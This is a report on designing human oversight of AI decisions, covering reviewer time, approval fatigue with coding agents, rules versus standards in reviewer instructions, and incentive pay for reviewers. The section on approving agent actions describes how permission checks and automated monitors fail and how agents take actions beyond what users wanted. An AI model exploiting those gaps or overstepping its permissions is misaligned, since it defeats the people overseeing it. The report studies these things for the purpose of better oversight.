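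Giving reviewers more time is only worth the money if errors are expensive later. Mark Lemley, a patent scholar, had argued that letting the courts weed out bad patents was cheaper than examining every application thoroughly. Frakes and Wasserman concluded the opposite in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019). According to the legal review site Jotwell, they estimated that doubling examiners' time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in later application and court costs. In this report's terms, they found that better first-line review would cost less than relying on the second line.

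The benefits agency can make the same calculation. Checking only the doubtful drafts frees 800 hours, enough to spend 30 minutes on each doubtful draft instead of six. If this raised the catch rate from 80% to 90%, reviewers would correct 24 more errors for an extra £16,000, or £667 each, compared with about £23 for each error the six-minute check removes. It might be worth spending £667 to correct a wrongly refused disability claim, but not a small mistake in a payment. The agency could measure the effect of extra time by giving randomly chosen batches different limits, say four, six and ten minutes per draft, and comparing the results.

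### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers might stay more independent if they made up their own minds before seeing the AI's answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this idea with 48 German-speaking physicians, 18 of whom were still final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but it got 90% of the first ten recordings right, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

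Deciding first didn't help the physicians on the last ten recordings. Those who did so gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers had not become less accurate during the experiment, so seeing the AI's answers was leading them to change correct ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had got worse.

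The physicians also lowered accuracy while the AI was working well. On the first ten recordings, they and the AI together got 81% right, compared with 90% for the AI alone. An error rate of 10% is far above the benefits agency's break-even rate, but these reviewers had a much higher break-even rate. When the AI is wrong one time in ten, even a reviewer who catches every mistake lowers accuracy if they change more than one in nine of its correct answers to wrong ones.

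Schlicker and colleagues suggest that an organisation should define success in advance. It could require the reviewer and the AI together to beat the AI alone, or only to do no worse than the reviewer would alone. The physicians didn't beat the AI alone when it was good, and when it was bad they did worse than they would have without it.

This was a small trial, and hospital systems rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 recordings. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, which may also have confused people. Deciding first may still help in other jobs and keep a reviewer's skills from fading. But it takes longer, and an employer shouldn't pay for that time on the assumption that accuracy will improve.

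Unlike the physicians, who trusted themselves too little, the fact-checkers in the American experiment trusted themselves too much. One difference is that the fact-checkers saw a reliable probability for each statement and the right answer straight afterwards. The physicians got a single high accuracy figure at the start, which soon stopped being true. Anyone who gives reviewers an accuracy figure for an AI should keep checking that the figure is still correct.

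### A job that people can do

Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases also changes how they experience the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found it frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the AI's weak spots, making sure that borderline answers got a fair mark, or concentrating on answers they enjoyed marking.

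The participants wanted to know exactly what their role was and how the AI had arrived at its marks. They also wanted to contribute something that mattered and to have colleagues to discuss the work with. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to SMART, a psychological model of good work that stands for stimulation, mastery, agency, relatedness and tolerable demands. The workshops recorded how the work felt, so they are not evidence that happier reviewers catch more errors.

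At six minutes a draft, a reviewer at the benefits agency can check 70 drafts in a seven-hour day. If the agency sends every draft for review, about two of those 70 will be wrong. If it sends only the doubtful ones, about eight will be wrong, which gives the reviewer more reason to keep looking. But doubtful drafts are probably harder for people too, so six minutes may no longer be enough to catch 80% of the errors. A full day of them could also be exhausting. Mixing in some easier work, or letting reviewers discuss hard cases together, would take some time but might make the job bearable for longer than a month.

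In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh recommend giving people oversight duties only if they also get the time, training, authority and expertise to act on what they find. Their advice comes from fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists who test AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks.

### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent can ask for permission hundreds of times in one session, and after a while people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of requests. Five months later, the company reported 97%.

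Many users turn off approval requests altogether. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to an earlier Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that users trust the agent more. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time.

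Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in that script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how an action can be harmless alone but dangerous because of what the agent did earlier, so the request may not contain the information a reviewer needs.

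If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent is in effect working alone, regardless of what company policy says. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore proposes that firms measure how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and check the quality of a sample.

One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. An agent needs far fewer permissions if it works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can't damage anything outside. Anthropic's sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Other products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, which makes sense because Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than commands. But fewer requests won't be enough. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most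 dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired.

Software can take over some of the checking. In Anthropic's March tests, its automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. A wrong block usually does little harm because Claude tries another way. A wrong reversal therefore has a small weight in the break-even formula, and the check can be strict. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, finds that an automatic reviewer is often the only alternative to constant permission requests, but that users may have little or no control over it.

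People can then concentrate on a short list of actions that always need their approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, makes the user watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves.

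Even a short list of actions to review can fail if it only prompts the user for approval. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users who wrote permission rules for their agents in advance ended up with weaker protection than users who decided case by case. Their agents carried out 148 actions that went too far, and the users had personally approved 133 of them under their own rules telling the agent to ask. It is safer to forbid an action that nobody should ever approve. Anthropic's automated check forbids sending code or passwords to outsiders, and a user who wants to do so anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

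## Writing the reviewer's instructions: exact rules or general standards

Whoever writes the reviewers' instructions has to choose which answers to fix in advance, as rules, and which to leave to judgement, as standards. A ban on sending passwords to outsiders is an easy rule to write because almost nobody has a good reason to send them, but few of the decisions that reach a reviewer at the benefits agency are so clear. Lawmakers also have to choose between rules and standards, and economists who study law have a way of comparing the costs of each.

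### What rules and standards cost

A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour must first find out what speed is safe. If it bans "excessive speed" instead, it avoids that work, but every driver, police officer and judge then has to decide what is excessive. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) concludes that rules typically cost more to write and standards cost more to apply.

Rules therefore suit questions that come up often and in much the same form, while standards suit rare and varied ones. A rule is worth writing if

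number of cases × (time saved per case + errors avoided per case × harm per error) > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a rule about late claims would cost the benefits agency £2,000 in staff time and legal advice to write, and would save reviewers a minute per draft, or about 33p. It would pay for itself after 6,000 drafts, which would take a year if reviewers see 500 late claims a month. If the rule also prevented one £100 mistake in every hundred drafts, it would pay for itself in three months. A rule about whether someone who lives on a boat counts as a local resident might cost just as much to write. With five such claims a month, it would take 25 years to pay for itself even if it saved as much per draft, so the agency should leave those claims to reviewers' judgement.

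Kaplow also argues that people who can easily look up how a rule applies before they act are more likely to do what its author wanted, whereas under a standard they may learn what it meant only afterwards. For example, a reviewer told to correct "unfair" drafts finds out what their supervisor considers unfair only when the supervisor questions an override.

Exact rules give the wrong answer in some cases. If the speed limit is 55, driving at 54 in thick fog is legal but dangerous, while driving at 56 on an empty road in good weather is illegal but fairly safe. A legislature could set different limits for fog, rain and darkness, but drivers would then have to remember them all. Kaplow treats the choice between simple and complex laws as separate from the choice between rules and standards. Some of the errors that people blame on rules come from keeping the rules simple, and a vague standard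 applied crudely can produce the same errors.

An organisation can also use both general standards and exact rules. Facebook's public Community Standards have included terms that moderators have to interpret, such as "glorifying violence". The company also gave moderators unpublished, exact directions for handling graphic images, according to accounts cited by Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. Facebook had good reason to write detailed rules because thousands of moderators were making the same kind of decision all day.

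### An experiment on wheelchair access

Laux and colleagues tested the theory on 307 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. The participants worked as data annotators, people who label images or text that developers use to train AI. Each annotator looked at the same 100 photographs of building entrances and marked whether each entrance was barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair.

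The researchers randomly gave each person one of three instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout:

- The full rules required entrances to be "step-less", allowed a doorstep or curb with a "maximum height of 2cm", and added that "Ramps must feature a handrail".
- The incomplete rules also required a step-free entrance but allowed a small doorstep "if technically necessary". They asked for ramps that were easy to use and safe, and left out the handrail and the two centimetres.
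- The standard required only that entrances be "accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person".

Everyone received £4.50 for the task, which took less than five minutes on average. Half could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

| Group | Correct labels | Seconds per image | Seconds per correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 2.56 | 3.42 |
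| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | Not significantly different from full rules | – |
| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 | 3.45 |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% | 2.47 | 3.16 |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% | 3.14 | 3.92 |
| Full rules with bonus | 86.7% | 3.4 | 3.92 |

Annotators took longer to apply the rules than the standard, the opposite of what the economic theory predicts. When each picture gets only a few seconds, checking for a handrail takes longer than forming an impression. But annotators made so many fewer mistakes with the rules that the time per correct label hardly changed. The bonus raised the time per correct label by 24%.

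The bonus was also expensive. Based on their average accuracy, roughly two-thirds of eligible annotators probably won it, at an average cost of about £2 per eligible annotator. It produced about two more correct labels per hundred, so each extra one cost around £1, compared with 6p for an ordinary correct label. A smaller or better-designed bonus might have done as well for less. An annotator who got only 75% of labels right already had a slightly better than even chance of winning, and so had limited reason to try harder.

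When each instruction was analyzed separately, the bonus made a statistically significant difference only under the full rules. Annotators who spent longer on the task also tended to be more accurate under the full rules, but not under the other instructions. A plausible explanation is that extra effort helps only people who know what to look for. For example, looking at a picture for longer won't teach someone that a ramp needs a handrail.

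Laux and colleagues report that rules raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, but their regression implies a gain of between 10 and 11 points from a starting level of 74.9%. The regression, which controls for age, education and experience, gives a coefficient of 0.13 for rules and a constant of 4.27. That constant makes sense only if they used the logarithm of the accuracy percentage, so the coefficient means an improvement of about 14%. The raw averages are consistent with this.

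Annotators also found the rules more helpful. Of those given the full rules, 56% said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43% of those given the standard. They reported trouble with fewer images, an average of 14 compared with 18.

### Why the experiment may flatter rules

One of the researchers decided the correct labels by applying the full rules. A second researcher labelled 20 of the images and agreed on all of them, but this only shows that two people can apply the same rules in the same way. An annotator working under the standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp alone even though it has no handrail, and the researchers would mark this as a mistake.

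This could explain a lot of the result. Most of the benefit of rules came from the 50 entrances the researchers labelled as having barriers. Annotators got 60% of these right under the standard and 76% under the full rules, a difference of eight pictures. If the set included eight ramps whose only fault was a missing handrail, and only the rules group caught them, those ramps alone would account for the difference.

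Laux and colleagues respond that annotators with the full rules still made mistakes, that the rules came from German building codes, and that a variety of opinions isn't useful when judging access for disabled people. These are fair points. An employer who has settled on a definition usually wants people to follow it, and the experiment is good evidence that writing the definition down helps. It is weaker evidence that rules make people better at finding entrances a wheelchair user can actually get through. To test that, researchers would have to ask wheelchair users to judge the entrances, then score all three groups against their answers.

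The task also differed from review, because the annotators never saw an AI's answer. They had to label every picture themselves, whereas a reviewer can simply accept a draft. A clear rule might help reviewers more than it helped annotators, by giving them firm grounds to object, or it might help less if they don't bother to apply it. The researchers also chose a frequent, uniform task, for which rules should already work better in theory. They acknowledge that a medical expert working through unusual cases might do better under a standard.

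The incomplete rules took about as long to apply as the full rules but raised accuracy by only two points over the standard. One reason may be that nobody can tell from a photograph whether a doorstep was "technically necessary". An instruction can look precise and still depend on a fact the reviewer can't check. Before issuing a rule, its author should look at a few real files to see whether they contain all the information the rule requires.

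### Warning reviewers without telling them what to do

Professionals who review AI advice often don't get even a general standard to apply. In the European hiring and lending experiment, users of the generic AI got a warning about discrimination but no criteria for when to override the AI. Despite the warning, they favoured men over women, whereas professionals who worked without AI favoured women.

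The professionals chose the applicant the AI clearly favored only about 55% of the time, so they weren't simply copying it. Most would have earned more by following it. They seem to have given its advice a little weight in every case, whether or not they had grounds to trust it. The warning gave them a reason to distrust the AI but didn't help them tell which recommendations to reject.

The professionals' request for better guidance on overrides came from 13 volunteers whom Gaudeul and colleagues spoke to after the experiment. The volunteers also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out to be right, and they showed no wish to challenge their employer's guidelines. Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 professionals, and the experiment can't show that override criteria would have reduced discrimination, because nobody in it received any. But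 if reviewers generally defer to their employer in this way, the employer's written instructions matter a great deal. An employer who wants fairness to come before performance should say so there, because reviewers who have to guess may well assume the opposite.

### Who benefits from discretion

American bail judges work under something close to a standard. They should release most defendants before trial while limiting the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. In one large city, judges also see an algorithm's recommendation, which they are free to override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved, so the paper estimated it using the fact that similar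 defendants are assigned to stricter and more lenient judges more or less at random.

When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than a coin toss. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

Both groups overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants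 the algorithm rated low-risk, and their accuracy didn't improve.

A strict rule against overriding would have improved the decisions of most of these judges but worsened those of the best ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to focus on the information the best ones use. An organisation could list that information in its instructions as acceptable reasons for an override. But the survey only records what judges said mattered to them, so the organisation would need to check that the listed reasons lead to better decisions.

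### A rule that did worse than discretion

The American federal probation service tried both approaches at once. Its officers place each person in one of four supervision levels, using a risk score calculated from 15 facts about that person. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined the records of 259,571 people. Officers had changed the level for about 11% of them, almost always upwards.

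Some of these overrides followed a fixed policy that let officers raise anyone in certain categories, mainly people convicted of sex offences, whatever their score. Other overrides were discretionary, and the officer had to write a full justification for each one. A supervisor had to approve both kinds.

The researchers measured how well the levels separated people who were arrested again within two years from people who weren't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For people moved to a higher level under the sex-offence policy, the figure was 0.66 with the original levels and 0.51 with the new ones. For discretionary overrides, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. Neither kind of override improved prediction, but the simple sex-offence rule removed almost all the useful information in the risk score. It put 93% of the people it covered in the top level, including thousands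 whom the score had rated low-risk. Only 14% of those in the top level were arrested again, compared with 19% of everyone under supervision.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the policy. It counts any new arrest, while a policy on sex offenders is presumably meant to prevent rarer and more serious crimes. Closer supervision may also have stopped some people from offending, which would make a correct override look like a false alarm. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both figures cover the same people, so they would match whatever effect supervision had.

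Research from Georgia suggests that the level of supervision can affect reoffending. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people on parole whose risk scores were close to the line between two supervision levels. Among those whose officer chose a stricter level than the algorithm recommended, 55% were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% when the officer followed the algorithm. They describe the assignment of officers as random, and used it to estimate that stricter overrides reduced reoffending. More lenient overrides had no significant effect, so they may have saved staff time without much increase in reoffending. Powell works for the agency that supervises these people.

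This still doesn't prove that the Georgia officers chose the right people. Closer supervision might have helped anyone near the cutoff, in which case the agency could have done as well by choosing among them at random. The two studies differ partly on what an override is for. Officers may make worse predictions than the algorithm and still prevent crimes. The benefits agency has an easier task, because a claimant's right to a payment doesn't depend on what the reviewer decides. Its instructions can define an error as a decision that the eligibility rules don't support.

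Whether a fact justifies an override depends on what the AI system has already taken into account. The federal officers' written reasons most often mentioned drug or alcohol problems, which came up in a quarter of the cases where the researchers could identify a reason. The score already included these problems, so an officer who raises someone's level because of them may be counting the same fact twice. The better bail judges, however, counted drug use among the important factors because their algorithm left it out. A list of acceptable reasons borrowed from another organisation could therefore easily be wrong, and even a good list may need changing when the supplier updates the system.

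### A threshold that still needs judgement

In Laux's hiring example, where the tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the reviewer would need 3.2 women, which in practice means four, to meet the developer's 80% threshold. With ten applicants in each group, the threshold allows fewer women than men only once the tool picks five men, when four women are enough. For a small employer, the threshold usually requires at least as many women as men, though it may have seemed more flexible when the developer wrote it.

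The threshold also leaves open whether the reviewer should invite another woman, drop one of the men, or report the problem and leave the list alone. A difference of one person could easily be chance. But if the tool picked 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women over a year, the ratio would be the same and chance would be a very poor explanation. A reviewer who sees one vacancy at a time can't tell these situations apart. It would make more sense for the reviewer to record every shortfall and for a second-line auditor to apply the threshold to the year's total.

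Ali Shah of the consulting firm Accenture objected to the example on the same Oxford Internet Institute podcast. In Shah's experience, companies no longer let technical teams choose such numbers and start from their goals and values. That approach may produce better thresholds or none at all, but someone at the company must still tell the reviewer what to do about four men and three women.

### New instructions for the benefits agency

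Suppose the agency's current instruction is "Check the draft carefully and correct it if it is wrong or unfair." To replace it, the agency could start by asking several reviewers to decide the same 100 or so old drafts independently. The drafts they disagree about will show where the instruction is unclear. The agency should then group these drafts by the question that divided the reviewers, such as whether a stay in hospital excuses a late claim. It can write rules for the questions that keep coming up and leave the rare ones to a senior reviewer, who would apply a general standard.

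It also has to decide how much evidence a reviewer needs. The agency considers a wrongly refused claim five times as bad as a wrongly paid one. If q is the probability that a refusal is wrong, overriding it does less expected harm than approving it when

5 × q > 1 − q

which means when q is above one-sixth, or about 17%. Taken literally, the agency would pay many claims that are probably invalid, and the law may not allow it to. A more sensible use of the figure is to decide when to look further. If the chance that the refusal is wrong is below one in six, the reviewer approves it. If it is between one in six and one in two, they call the claimant or escalate the case. Above that, they override.

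Reviewers can't measure probabilities like these while reading a file, so the author of the instruction has to translate them into things a reviewer can see. For a benefit with an income limit and a deadline for claims, the result might look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| When to override a refusal | Correct the draft if it is wrong or unfair. | Override if a date, income figure or household detail in the draft is wrong and the correct one makes the claimant eligible. Also override if the claim is up to 14 days late because the claimant was in hospital or a close relative died. |
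| What evidence is enough | Use your judgement. | One document, such as a payslip or hospital letter, is enough if nothing in the file contradicts it. Write down which document you used. Do not override because of a fact the draft has already dealt with correctly. |
| When to look further | Not mentioned. | If one missing fact could change the result, call the claimant. The call does not count towards your time per draft. |
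| What to escalate | Refer difficult cases to a supervisor. | Escalate any other reason for a late claim, documents that contradict each other, and any refusal that follows the rules but seems clearly unjust. The senior reviewer decides whether the claimant could reasonably have applied on time. |

The new instruction gives reviewers rules for common problems and has the senior reviewer apply a standard to the rest. The last row matters because the rules will sometimes be wrong. For example, someone who spent the whole claim period caring for a dying friend has neither of the listed excuses, and without a way to escalate, the reviewer would have to refuse the claim or break the rule.

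Laux argued on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that handing an overseer two sheets of paper proves only that they received instructions. The agency could test whether the instructions work by randomly giving half its reviewers the old wording and half the new, then asking them all to review the same past drafts. A panel should settle the right answers from the eligibility law without using the new wording. Otherwise the agency would repeat the weakness of the wheelchair experiment and reward reviewers for agreeing with its own instructions. The agency would need about 200 decisions on wrong drafts under each version to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 90% with reasonable confidence, and more if some reviewers are much better than others. It should also count wrong reversals, since an instruction that encourages overrides can increase those as well as the catch rate.

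After that, a small group of senior reviewers could meet every month to go through the cases that reviewers escalated, the overrides that a supervisor questioned, and the decisions that claimants overturned on appeal. If the same question has come up ten times, the group writes a rule for it and adds a real example. If a rule keeps producing answers that the group thinks are wrong, the group changes it or returns the question to reviewers' judgement. For example, if several late claims came from people whose letters had gone to an old address, the group might add this to the list of accepted excuses and name the evidence that proves it, such as a recently dated tenancy agreement.

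Adding an exception for every dispute would eventually make the instruction too long to use in six minutes. The group should remove exceptions that hardly anyone needs and go back to sending those cases to the senior reviewer. It should also date each version, so that nobody criticises a reviewer for a June decision that broke a rule the agency wrote in July.

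## Paying reviewers so that careful checking is worth their while

Clear instructions define what counts as an error, but reviewers still have to look for errors. At the benefits agency, a proper check takes six minutes. The AI's drafts are right 97 times out of 100, so a reviewer who approves every draft after 30 seconds is right about as often. Whether reviewers do the longer check depends partly on what they get for it.

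### When accepting the AI's answer makes sense

Holstein and colleagues express this choice as a formula. A reviewer can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or work the case out alone, which costs them λ in time and concentration. Either way they gain γ if the final decision is right and lose β if it is wrong. P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and P_H is the chance that the reviewer would be. Then

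value of accepting = P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

value of working it out = P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

and a reviewer who wants to come out ahead accepts the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a reviewer earns £1 for a correct decision, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would give up 10p to avoid working out a case. They will accept the AI's answer unless their own is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right. If they would get 85% of cases right, they will accept the answers of an AI that gets only 76% right. They may already know both figures, in which case training them to judge the AI better would not help.

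An employer can narrow the gap by making checking easier or by raising the stakes, since γ + β is the whole difference between being right and being wrong. To close it completely, Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for reviewers who work a case out alone and get it right. The right size is

θ = λ ÷ P_H

which in the example is 10p ÷ 0.85, or just under 12p. The reviewer would collect it 85% of the time, so on average it is worth 10p, exactly what the effort costs. In practice, employers can't see what effort costs each person. The formula also gives the largest bonuses to the least accurate reviewers, which their colleagues might resent.

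### An experiment with three pay schemes

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 Americans recruited online. Each had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's guess and its confidence on the screen. They could accept the guess or classify the image themselves. If they chose to do it themselves, the guess disappeared and they picked from 16 categories. The researchers chose ten images that people usually do better on, ten that the AI does better on and ten where the two are about equal. The AI's guess was correct about half the time.

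The three groups of 60 could all earn up to £1.80, but in different ways.

| Pay scheme | Accepting a correct guess | Solving correctly | Accuracy | AI guesses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | 6p | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 6p | 63.2% | 13.0% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 9p if the AI's confidence was below 50%, otherwise 3p | 65.3% | 19.9% |

Both bonuses made people far less willing to accept the AI's guess. The flat bonus seems to have lowered accuracy slightly, while the targeted bonus seems to have raised it. Most of the reported gain came from images where people do better than the AI and images where the AI does better than people. On the images where people do better, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The targeted group also found the work more demanding and finished fewer images, an average of 23.6 compared with 25.4 under standard pay.

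The paper's claim that both accuracy differences are highly significant is hard to believe. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an effect that small normally gives a t-statistic of about 0.5, but the paper reports 5. Researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance.

The weighting seems to explain this. Holstein and colleagues reasonably gave more weight to participants whose scores they could measure more precisely. Under their formula, a typical participant has a weight of about 110, so each group's weights add up to roughly 6,500. The reported t-statistic is almost exactly what 6,500 people per group would produce. If the software counted the weights as people, the results look far more certain than they are. With 60 people per group, the gain on the images that suited people would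 have a t-statistic of about 1.4, so it could easily be due to chance too.

The fall in acceptance is still clearly significant after this correction, with t-statistics of about 7 and 9. Its size is less certain, because the formula gives very large weights to people who almost never accepted a guess. Averaging the paper's separate figures for the three kinds of image gives acceptance rates of 48%, 21% and 33%, instead of 50.5%, 13.0% and 19.9%. Accuracy, averaged the same way, is 64%, 64% and 68%. A four-point gain would matter to an employer, but it would be barely detectable with 60 people per group. The experiment is good evidence that a small bonus changes whether people accept an AI's answer, but weak evidence that it makes them more accurate.

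People can also say they are working alone when they aren't. Under the flat bonus, participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% under standard pay and 32% under the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues treat this as gaming. Some of these matches must have been honest, since the AI was right on half the images and anyone who solved those correctly would give the same answer. But participants also admitted to gaming. One wrote that when they were fairly sure and the AI agreed, they "would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment."

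A reviewer at the benefits agency could do the same by clicking "decide myself" and retyping the AI's draft. The agency would then have paid for an independent decision without getting one. Paying for results would be better, but it has its own problems.

### Why accuracy pay costs more as the AI improves

Accuracy pay rewards a correct final decision, whoever got it right. Take an agency reviewer who earns a fee for each case, so that any extra time comes out of their own pocket. A careful check takes five and a half minutes longer than a glance, which at £20 an hour is worth £1.83. It catches 80% of errors instead of 10%. If 3% of drafts are wrong, it therefore turns a wrong decision into a right one in 3% × 70%, or 2.1%, of cases. Leaving wrong reversals aside, the careful check is worth the reviewer's time only if

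2.1% × reward per correct case ≥ £1.83

which requires a reward of about £87. If the AI improves until only 0.5% of drafts are wrong, care makes a difference in just 0.35% of cases and the reward has to be about £524. The agency would owe this for almost every draft, including the thousands that were right before anyone opened them. Its monthly bill for 10,000 drafts would be about £870,000 with the original system and £5.2 million with the better one. The time it takes to check them all is worth £20,000.

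Counting wrong reversals raises the reward needed at a 3% error rate to about £162, because careful reviewers also spoil some correct drafts. At a 0.5% error rate, careful checking does more harm than good, so no reward is large enough.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call the rising cost of vigilance the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to an article by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, employers might rationally respond by putting off adopting better AI, letting it work unsupervised and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that Guan and others reached a related conclusion in 2025, that the most accurate machine may not give the best overall results once people adjust their behaviour to it.

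Qichuan Yin, Ziwei Su and Shuangning Li prove two general versions of the paradox in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a reviewer chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort catches more of the AI's errors but with diminishing returns. The reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. The employer sees only which final decisions were correct, and pay cannot fall below zero.

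The first theorem covers pay that rises by a fixed amount for each correct decision, for reviewers who care only about their average earnings. To keep effort above any given level, the employer must pay at least

C ÷ p

per case, where p is the AI's error rate and C depends on the effort required. When errors become six times rarer, this minimum becomes six times higher, as it did when the agency's reward went from £87 to £524. Spot checks don't help. If the agency verifies only one case in ten, it has to pay ten times as much for each verified case, about £873 at a 3% error rate.

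The second theorem allows any pay rule that depends only on accuracy, such as a prize for a high monthly score or a payment for agreeing with other reviewers. The minimum now grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1 ÷ p. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, it rises by about half when the error rate falls from 3% to 0.5%. It still grows without limit as errors become rarer, and it grows faster if reviewers value each extra pound less than the one before.

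An employer can avoid these results by changing the assumptions behind them. For example, the agency could let pay fall by paying a fixed fee and deducting £87 for each wrong decision. A careful reviewer would lose only about 52p a case on average, while one who glanced would lose £2.36, and the difference covers the cost of checking. But a single mistake would cost the reviewer more than four hours' wages, or 26 hours' wages at the lower error rate. Few people would accept those terms, and employment law might forbid them.

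A less harsh way is to offer one prize for a whole batch. If the agency pays £380 when all of a reviewer's 100 decisions are correct, a reviewer who checks carefully wins 55% of the time, and one who only glances wins 6% of the time. That difference is enough to make careful checking worthwhile, and the prize costs only about £2.08 per case. When the error rate falls to 0.5%, a batch of 600 cases with a prize of £2,283 has almost the same effect and cost per case. The cost per case grows without limit only if the batch stays the same size while errors become rarer.

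The batch prize has practical problems, though. The agency would have to establish the right answer to every case in the batch, which is more work than the review itself. Careful reviewers would lose the prize almost half the time, and anyone who learned of their own mistake early in the batch would have no reason to keep trying.

All these schemes also assume that reviewers know how often the AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* studies what happens when workers misjudge this. If the agency's reviewers think the AI errs 0.5% of the time when the true figure is 3%, an £87 reward makes careful checking seem worth about 31p, far less than the £1.83 it costs. A supplier that exaggerates its AI's accuracy could therefore make a well-designed pay scheme ineffective.

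Faced with such costs, an employer may give up on careful work altogether. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, analyse this choice with a simple model in which careful work always succeeds and careless work usually does. To get careful work, the employer must pay for each success at least

extra cost of careful work ÷ chance that careless work fails

With the agency's £1.83 and a 3% chance of failure, this comes to £61, which is less than £87 because the model's careful worker never misses an error. Only £1.83 of the £61 covers the effort. The other £59 is a reward the employer can't avoid paying, because careless workers would succeed 97% of the time and collect the money too.

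Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier, so firms must offer a larger reward to get careful work. Some firms then find it cheaper to replace jobs that need judgement with narrow, low-paid jobs that don't, even though careful work would create more value. Both the firm and the worker can end up worse off than before they had AI. This is most likely where workers have few alternatives, because firms must pay people with better options well anyway.

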